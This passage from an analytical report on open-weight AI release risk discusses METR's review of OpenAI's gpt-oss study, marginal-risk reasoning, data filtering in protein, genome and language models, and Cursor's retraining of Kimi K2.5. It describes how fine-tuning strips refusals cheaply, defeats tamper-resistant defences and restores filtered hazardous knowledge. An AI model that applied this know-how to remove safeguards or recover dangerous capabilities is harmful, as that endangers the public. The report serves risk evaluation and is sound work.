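TroubleshootingBench gives some idea of where such notes would matter. The scientists who wrote it drew on procedures from their own work and changed several steps in any that were based on a publication. Every model fell short of the 36.4% baseline. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on errors planted in procedures from the internet, whereas a biology company could train on records of its own failed experiments and how it fixed them. The model had the most room to improve on the kind of knowledge that laboratories keep to themselves, but nobody knows how many points such records would add.

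### METR's review

OpenAI asked a small group of outsiders to check the method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. After OpenAI's review, METR kept its conclusions but removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

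METR's review was deliberately narrow and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. This last condition excludes any proposal to test the model on private data that OpenAI cannot get, though it is sensible for a company with a release date.

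METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some clearly improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' scores, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also trained on the procedures with planted errors in response to METR's advice to use training material more like ProtocolQA.

The tally of adopted recommendations is less clear. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the rows of METR's own table add up to eight:

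| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR cites the model card for the figure of nine, but the card gives only a combined count for all the outside reviewers. It reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR's figure may come from that count of urgent recommendations.

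METR and OpenAI disagreed more seriously about the threshold for a High rating. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a High rating seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides by "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

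Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below the High threshold the fine-tuned model was. If private data would add five points, that would be enough to lift a model over the threshold from three points below, but not from 20. OpenAI publishes expert baselines for the individual tests, but METR could not establish which of them a model would have to beat.

METR also mentions, in a footnote, a case that OpenAI's threat model leaves out. Suppose a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and then releases the new weights. An attacker could download those weights and train them further. In the notation introduced earlier, where $S(M, D, C)$ is the best score anyone could reach from model $M$ with data $D$ and computing power $C$, the attacker could reach

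$$S(M', D_A, C_A) \quad \text{rather than} \quad S(M, D_A, C_A)$$

where $M'$ is the start-up's model and $D_A$ and $C_A$ are the attacker's own data and computing power. The attacker would benefit from the start-up's laboratory records without ever seeing them, because the start-up had already trained a model on them. Nobody in this chain needs bad intentions until the last step.

Wallace and colleagues accept that training a model for ordinary science can also give it dangerous skills. But their experiments simulate one attacker who gathers the data and trains the model, so they provide little evidence of what that attacker could do by starting from a well-equipped company's work. This is the largest omission for the study of private data, and it is odd that the paper puts it in a footnote.

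### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI had a second reason for thinking the release acceptable. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible. If an attacker can already download something equally useful, withholding gpt-oss would achieve little. In terms of test scores, the added risk depends on

$$\max\left(0,\; S_{\text{new}} - \max_j S_j\right)$$

where $S_{\text{new}}$ is the best score anyone can reach from the new model and $S_j$ is the best from existing open model $j$.

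OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without fine-tuning them. This makes its argument more cautious, because fine-tuning would probably have raised the other models' scores and made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

Private data also weakens this argument less than it weakens the claim about High. A company that could make gpt-oss more dangerous with its laboratory records could probably do the same with Kimi K2. If the records raised both models' scores by ten points, the gap between them would stay the same. But nobody has checked whether the gains would be equal. OpenAI had reduced the biology data in its model's training, so new biology data might improve gpt-oss more than a rival already trained on plenty.

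Two models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run. Wallace and colleagues say this could affect risk, but they left it out of their comparison. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters and need more hardware, so a small group might be able to retrain gpt-oss but not the other two.

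OpenAI's conclusion also depends on timing, since the same weights might have looked like a real advance if the company had finished its tests earlier. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests. According to OpenAI's model card, they performed well enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the field.

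Each release in a series can pass this test even as the series reaches a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the danger threshold on a benchmark is 70% and the best open model scores 52%. If every new release beats the previous best by three points, each adds little, but the sixth reaches 70%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to whether one company's decision will change much, but it cannot show that the models people can already download are safe.

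The study's conclusion also became broader. The 2025 abstract said that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In its 2026 ICLR abstract, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited". Both abstracts describe the same experiments, which support the later conclusion fairly well for attackers who resemble OpenAI's imagined adversary, but less well for a chain that runs through the start-up.

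### Inkling and other open releases of 2026

Thinking Machines used much of the same reasoning when it released Inkling, a far larger open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI's work and describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities" and tests by four outside organisations. FAR.AI covered biology, cybersecurity and other dangerous uses, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI tested for general misuse and harm to vulnerable users.

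The fine-tuning Thinking Machines describes covers only the first part of what OpenAI did. The company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous skills, but it describes no training to improve those skills. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) likewise refers to "refusal-suppressed variants" used to estimate the model's ability with its safeguards removed. The company found that these versions remained comparable to existing open models, but it published no scores for them.

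Thinking Machines' test is worthwhile because removing refusals accounted for a good part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, but it gives a much weaker bound than OpenAI's. In the invented example from the beginning, it would have found only the helpful-only version's score of 55%, while private data eventually brought the model to 74%.

Thinking Machines' own view of biology makes this a bigger problem. It suggests that a meaningful share of dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings that models learn from particular documents and cannot easily work out by reasoning. It therefore hopes that developers can keep this knowledge out of models by filtering data. If that is right, a deployer with the relevant documents could also add the knowledge through fine-tuning, and testing a model trained only to stop refusing would not reveal that risk. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning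 service, Tinker, so that customers can shape models with their own expertise.

Thinking Machines therefore defends the release mainly on marginal risk, arguing that people can already download models at least as strong in these fields. It calls not advancing the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility and its capacity for customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. These are better questions than the ones OpenAI addressed by comparing scores, but Thinking Machines gives few details of how it answered them.

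Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights, which Moonshot says reduced the model's hacking skills. Malicious fine-tuning could show how easily a deployer with its own hacking data could restore those skills.

Removing safeguards from such models can be very cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an experiment in which Yong and colleagues stripped the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, with about $500 of fine-tuning. The model kept nearly all of its abilities. OpenAI's hypothetical adversary had thousands of times as much to spend. Since almost anyone can afford to remove refusals, that larger budget would matter for teaching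 the model something new.

### Why the 2025 cyber scores no longer apply

The zeros on OpenAI's cyber ranges don't show what open models can do now. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. They used a different range from OpenAI's, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

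The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker. Still, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the whole attack on its own, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempt. The assessment describes no fine-tuning, so these scores measure what the model could do before further training.

The old fine-tuning result may be as out of date as the scores. Wallace and colleagues attributed the flat cybersecurity result mainly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. A model that can carry out 32 steps in a row has overcome many of those weaknesses. It may now be limited by a lack of specialised knowledge, and if so, a security company's private records could help it much more than 264 puzzles helped gpt-oss. Testing this would require repeating OpenAI's experiment on a current model.

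Wallace and colleagues expected open models to keep improving, warned that even small ones might eventually reach High, and called for ways to stop users from tuning models towards certain tasks. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines such defences against an attacker who controls the data, method and length of the training. A defence succeeds if the attacker ends up with a model that still refuses harmful requests or one that has lost its general ability. The paper's central finding is that these defences weaken as training continues. A developer who tests a defence with a short fine-tuning run may therefore overestimate its strength, and a company with an ordinary commercial reason to train for weeks could unintentionally weaken it.

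## Models trained without hazardous biological data

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data but never tested what the model could do after fine-tuning on the removed material. Other researchers have run that experiment on smaller models. A developer withholds a known body of data, the released model scores poorly on that subject, and someone who has the data then fine-tunes the model on it. This is the cleanest available test of whether a pre-release evaluation can miss capabilities that later data add.

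Researchers restored a skill that password-locked models already had, but filtered models were never trained on the hazardous data. The best experiments with filtered models also include a second model trained in the same way on the complete data, so that researchers can measure how much filtering lowered performance. If this second model scores 0.50 and the filtered model scores 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after, fine-tuning has restored three quarters of the loss.

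Most of this research uses biological models, which are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. They learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein or missing DNA letters in a genome, much as a language model learns to predict words. Scientists use them to study mutations and design medicines. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have removed viral sequences from the training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. Most of these sequences are public, so the experiments use them in place of data that a tester would not have.

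### Protein models with and without viruses

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions published the fullest version of the experiment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of models that learn by guessing hidden amino acids. At each size, they trained one model on a full protein database and others on versions filtered to remove viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

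One test repeated the training task on proteins the models had not seen. Another asked which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. The third, mutation prediction, is closest to practical use. Laboratories have made many altered versions of certain proteins and measured how well each one works. The model ranks the same versions by how plausible it finds them, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

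$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of versions and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of version $i$, assuming no ties. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.068 for the 650-million-parameter model. In smaller models, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Models of every size got worse at guessing hidden amino acids in viral proteins.

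The filter's effect grew with scale because the unfiltered version improved more. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 on viral mutation prediction and the filtered version gained 0.071, or 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23. A developer who tested a filter on a small model would therefore underestimate how much capability it removes from a large one and how much someone could regain by supplying the filtered-out data.

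The drop varied a lot around the average from virus to virus. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for only six of the 31 sets of viral measurements but slightly more than half of the total drop. They are the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that the largest model got worse at all. The drop for the influenza family was just 0.018. A filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins in general, so the same filter might remove more from a model design that is better at them.

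Filtering did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins, where the average loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the twin's at every size. (Loss in nats is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the right answer.) The largest filtered models even became slightly better at predicting which parts of non-viral proteins touch, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Widening the filter had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the filter for human-infecting viruses, but the gap to the twin's loss on viral proteins grew only about 1.6-fold, from 0.102 to 0.161 nats.

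### The price of restoring the data

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table shows the computing cost at the researchers' assumed price of four dollars an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. The dollar range for amino-acid guessing in the largest model comes directly from the study. The other dollar figures come from applying the same rate to the study's estimates of computing power.

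| Parameters | Drop in mutation correlation | Cost to restore amino-acid guessing | Cost to restore mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | not significant | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Recovery never needed more than 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in the original training. At 650 million parameters, it lowered the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats and raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, an increase few users would notice.

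The recovered model was also as good a starting point for further work as its twin. When the researchers trained the largest models on laboratory measurements, the recovered version finished within 0.001 of its twin on viral proteins, while the version whose viral sequences were never restored finished 0.063 behind.

More surprisingly, fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, which the filter would have allowed, raised the largest filtered model's viral correlation from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the twin. It closed 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements chosen to have no close relatives in the training data. The same training also improved the twin, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Still, a company with only harmless records could unintentionally recover part of a skill that the developer had tried to leave out, and neither the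 company nor the developer would have any reason to look for it.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery might become a real obstacle for much larger models, since it rises with size, but on their own figures that point is far off. The cost grew three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. At that rate, restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost roughly $600 to $4,500 in computing. This is a crude extrapolation from a study that trained each model only once, but the estimate is far below the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined adversary.

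The study's results are more encouraging about controlling the data. When the researchers filtered out only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model did worse on those families but about as well as before on the rest. Knowledge of one family did not readily substitute for knowledge of another, so someone who wants the model to handle a particular kind of virus needs sequences from that kind. For a newly discovered virus, those sequences might exist in only a few laboratories.

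### Evo 2

Maiwald and colleagues built their models for research and did not release them. Evo 2 is a DNA model that anyone can download. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. No otherwise identical model trained with those genomes exists, so researchers can measure how much capability fine-tuning adds but not what share of the capability lost to filtering it restores.

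In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

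On the 110 training genomes, the median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On the 12 unseen genomes, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not statistically significantly different from the control copy's 3.73. Much of the improvement on the training genomes must therefore have been memorisation, and the model was still not far from blind guessing on new viruses.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which mutations in the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus help it escape antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape mutation, so guessing gets 0.5. The original Evo 2 and the control did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, which suggests that some of what it learned carried over to an unfamiliar virus, but it was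 far less accurate than an existing tool built for the task, which scored 0.8.

The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model can read at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have lowered the scores. They also tested only prediction, not the generation of new sequences.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results from testing the same version of Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, a set of tests for such models. Before fine-tuning, the model's average correlation on mutation prediction for human viruses was 0.034, which is close to useless. After fine-tuning that took 28.9 hours of H100 time, or about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, it reached 0.164, similar to the score of an ESM-2 model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data.

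Training on some species quickly made the model better at predicting left-out species from the same genus, a group of close relatives. The effect was much weaker across genera. In one viral family, perplexity on a left-out genus fell by about 20%, and in another it did not fall significantly even after 2,000 training steps. This fits the protein study's finding about viral families.

Wei and colleagues also found that some of the ability was present before any fine-tuning. They used a few thousand laboratory measurements to fit a *probe*, a simple formula that makes predictions from the model's internal activity without changing the model. They got a correlation of 0.159 on the remaining mutations, nearly as high as after full fine-tuning. They concluded that the filtered model already contained relevant knowledge but did not use it in its ordinary output.

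The paper's own control makes this result less striking. The same kind of probe, fitted to Llama 3.1, a text model whose developers had not trained it on DNA sequences, scored about 0.104, and Evo 2 did 52.8% better. A model with no special knowledge of genomes could therefore reach roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score, presumably because the measurements used to fit the probe carried much of the information. A similar probe of Evo 2 for how deadly influenza strains are in mice reached a correlation of 0.46, against roughly 0.26 for Llama. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on influenza genomes improved its correlation by only about 5%.

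Both Evo 2 studies therefore suggest that testing the model's ordinary output can miss capabilities. Unlike a test on private data, however, they used only public measurements and genomes, so a developer could have run the same fine-tuning and fitted the same probes before release.

None of these scores comes close to measuring harm. A correlation of 0.164 means the model's ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the laboratory ranking. Wei and colleagues state that their findings do not show a real-world threat and that nobody could readily exploit the model's current abilities. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects a change in correlation with a change in biological risk.

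Low averages are only partly reassuring, however, because failures matter much less in misuse than in medicine, as Black and colleagues point out. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally proposes something new that works could be more worrying than one with better perplexity and no such successes. They call for tests designed to rule out harm with confidence, which would have to be sensitive enough to catch rare successes.

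### Filtering in language models

Data filtering has remained effective for longer in a language model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and others on text without hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

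The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless facts as proxies for dangerous ones. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not drop.

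Other developers' filters have removed less capability. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filtering reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred. Training-based defences teach a finished model to withstand later fine-tuning, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed. These defences have mostly delayed attackers rather than stopped them. In *A Few Steps Further*,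 all 72 runs against such defences left the model more harmful than at release.

Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the effect of filtering either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones learned no hazardous biology, whereas circuit-breaking quickly stopped working. This is good news for most deployers. It is consistent with the protein study, in which harmless measurements restored some of the missing skill, because there the model was trained on the same task that the test used. Wikipedia articles have little to do with laboratory virology, but a biotechnology company's ordinary records might be much more closely related to it.

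In the University of Oxford's announcement of these results (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A year later, Maiwald and colleagues, including several researchers from the institute where Casper worked on the study, estimated that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The four attacks in the 2025 study took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that a single full attack takes close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

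O'Brien and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the length of attack that their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the same number as enough training to recover the lost performance. Even if full recovery took ten times as long, the training would come to about $500, so the disagreement matters little for cost. O'Brien and colleagues had also already written that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more.

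The performance to recover was modest. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. Matching that model is much easier than making a filtered frontier model as capable as an unfiltered one.

Test scores after fine-tuning may also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. False documents cannot have taught the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models better at spotting patterns in the questions. The same effect may explain some of the knowledge that attacks appear to restore.

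### When data are the scarce input

Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of less than $100 assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expected obtaining that dataset to be the real bottleneck. The WMDP tests and their accompanying datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. If the data cost $20,000 and the computing $50, the data would account for more than 99% of the total. Hazardous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in, although nobody has studied how the effort put into a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

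For protein and genome models, this obstacle hardly exists. Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing sequences from their estimate, reasoning that most of the relevant data are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of such models but does not block it. Lack of skill has been another barrier, but GovAI argues that language models now help people remove safeguards from biological models. If so, access to data would be the main remaining barrier to restoring a filtered model's missing abilities when the data are not public.

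Even then, the cost of a dataset falls mainly on whoever makes it first, since anyone who later gets a leaked or shared copy pays almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, took the 24,453 documents they used in their attack from the WMDP project, and researchers can apply for a copy.

A vaccine manufacturer or defence laboratory already holds relevant records from its own work, so restoring a filtered subject would cost it little more than the $50 of computing. Filtering therefore protects less against such deployers than against outsiders, who would have to gather the data from scratch. It also widens the elicitation gap for these deployers. Testers who lack the archive will correctly report that the model shows little knowledge of the subject, and the better the filter works, the lower the score they measure will be.

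In the notation used earlier, filtering lowers $S(M, D_T, C_T)$, the best score that testers with data $D_T$ can reach. It lowers $S(M, D_i, C_i)$ much less when deployer $i$ holds the missing data. A developer who treats the lower test score as an equal reduction in risk is assuming that deployers will not obtain that data.

Some deployers would not need to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well, because a model can use a fact in its prompt without having learned it in training. A company that connects a filtered model to a searchable archive would get this benefit immediately. Adding circuit-breaking made the models fail such questions, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

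O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the dangerous passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact in one paper, but less so for an archive of thousands of failed experiments, where someone would have to find the relevant ones and put them together.

### Hacking skill and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in October 2026, when it left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company calls it its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. That is about a thousand times the size of the largest protein model above. Constantin reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

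The filter removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points separating K3 from the version trained with attack material, or about a sixth, so most of the improvement survived. Moonshot had greatly expanded the model's general training in the meantime, and many programming skills are also useful for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents but not for behaviour that a model can learn from many sources. Hacking skill seems to fall between the two.

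Moonshot also applied the filter late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, K3.1 Pro still has whatever K3 learned about attacks in pretraining, and Moonshot only left out further training on them. K3.1 Pro would then be much less ignorant than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had not seen the material at any stage. Recovering the missing points might take a few good demonstrations instead of a large dataset, as it did with the locked models.

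It is unknown whether it would. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and by early December nobody appeared to have published a test of fine-tuning the model on attack material. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before the new model existed. Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The results of a fine-tuning experiment would be unusually easy to interpret, because Moonshot has already measured the version trained with the material, which scored 90.5%. An outside team that reached that score would know it had restored everything the filter removed. A security firm that fine-tuned the model on years of private reports on real attacks might reach that score without noticing, or exceed it.

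## Models retrained on company and military data

Cursor, which makes a widely used programming tool, has already retrained a Moonshot model, though a security firm fine-tuning the later Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own files is still hypothetical. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from before and after retraining, so outsiders can see how much a commercial deployer improved a very large model after its release.

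### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model with 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot built it by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*. Before choosing it, Cursor compared it with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. One test covered software libraries, with questions drawn from occasions when an earlier Composer had needed to look something up. Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2%, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on another test, which involved predicting Cursor's unpublished code.

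Cursor deliberately ignored how well the three models performed as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. It had found that reinforcement learning can change these abilities drastically, which makes such scores less useful for predicting how good the final model will be. Cursor's finding is evidence from a deployer that tests of a released model can be a poor guide to the retrained one.

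Measures of knowledge were more useful. Cursor trained a smaller Qwen model on code for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Versions that were better at predicting code before the reinforcement learning earned more reward after it. Evaluators might be able to forecast the effects of retraining in a similar way, though three versions of one small model provide limited evidence.

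Cursor began training Composer 2 with continued pretraining, mostly on code. It then fine-tuned the model briefly on selected coding tasks and moved on to reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model made several attempts at each task, and training reinforced the better ones. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, with a working copy of Cursor's servers and the tools the finished model would have in the real product. Cursor updated all the model's parameters and never used the same task prompt twice.

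It also subtracted a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With invented values of $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the penalty is 2 points when $x$ is 3 and 18 points when $x$ is 99, so each extra step adds more to the penalty on a short, easy task than on a long one. Because the penalty trains the model to be economical, the finished model may score lower than it could if it worked for longer.

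Cursor discloses much more about its methods than about its data. It describes the pretraining text only as "a large code-dominated data mix", without giving its sources or size. It lists the types of reinforcement-learning tasks but doesn't identify the codebases or say whether any belonged to customers. Cursor seems to have used its own codebase to measure progress rather than to train the model. Some or most of the training code may have been public, so Composer 2 can't be used to measure how much private data improves a model.

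### What the retraining added

Cursor ran both models in the same *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests it on varied command-line tasks. CursorBench is Cursor's own test.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Gain in Cursor's harness |
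|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | 25.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 14.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 8.6 points |

On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at high effort. After retraining, it scored three points above Opus and less than three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An evaluator would have learned little from the released model's ranking about the retrained version that developers would soon be using.

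On SWE-bench Multilingual, however, the gain shrinks from 8.6 points to 0.7 if Composer is compared with Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5, which is 7.9 points higher than the score Cursor's setup got from the same weights. On Terminal-Bench, the same comparison shrinks the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9. Some of the apparent new ability is therefore familiarity with Cursor's tools, which Composer had been trained with and Kimi K2.5 had not. The largest gain in the table, on CursorBench, cannot be corrected this way because Moonshot published no score for that benchmark.

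### New skill or better use of old skill

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. To check this, Cursor tracked two scores during training, the average over all attempts and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in $K$ attempts. If a model solves task $j$ with probability $p_j$ on each independent attempt, the two scores over $N$ tasks are

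$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j, \qquad \text{best-of-}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_j)^K\right]$$

A hypothetical test with ten tasks shows why the second score matters. Five tasks are easy, two are hard, and the model never solves the other three.

| Model | Chance on each easy task | Chance on each hard task | Average | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
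| More consistent only | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| More consistent, with new skill | 90% | 30% | 51% | 70% |

When the model solves the easy tasks more consistently, its average score more than doubles, but its best-of-16 score stays the same because it already solved those tasks at least once in sixteen attempts. The best-of-16 score rises only when the model solves a task that it had failed in all sixteen attempts.

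Both scores rose during Composer 2's training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems, not just relying more on those it already knew. If so, an evaluator could not have found Composer 2's full ability by running the starting model many times and keeping the best answers. OpenAI used this method to estimate what a persistent attacker could get from gpt-oss.

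The result is weaker evidence of new skill than it appears. If the model starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task, all sixteen attempts will almost always fail, and any later success will look like a new skill. The model may also have failed a task only because it kept misusing one of Cursor's tools, and a little practice would then reveal programming skill it already had. The measurement also begins after the continued pretraining, so it can't show how much the model learned from the code itself.

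Reinforcement learning conveys few facts, so Composer 2 probably learned new combinations of skills from it, such as reading a log, forming a theory about the bug and testing that theory before editing anything. An evaluator might be able to teach these combinations without private files, but would need many realistic tasks and the computing power to train on them.

### A test built from the company's own work

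*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes how Cursor collects tasks for CursorBench from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies a task and an accepted solution.

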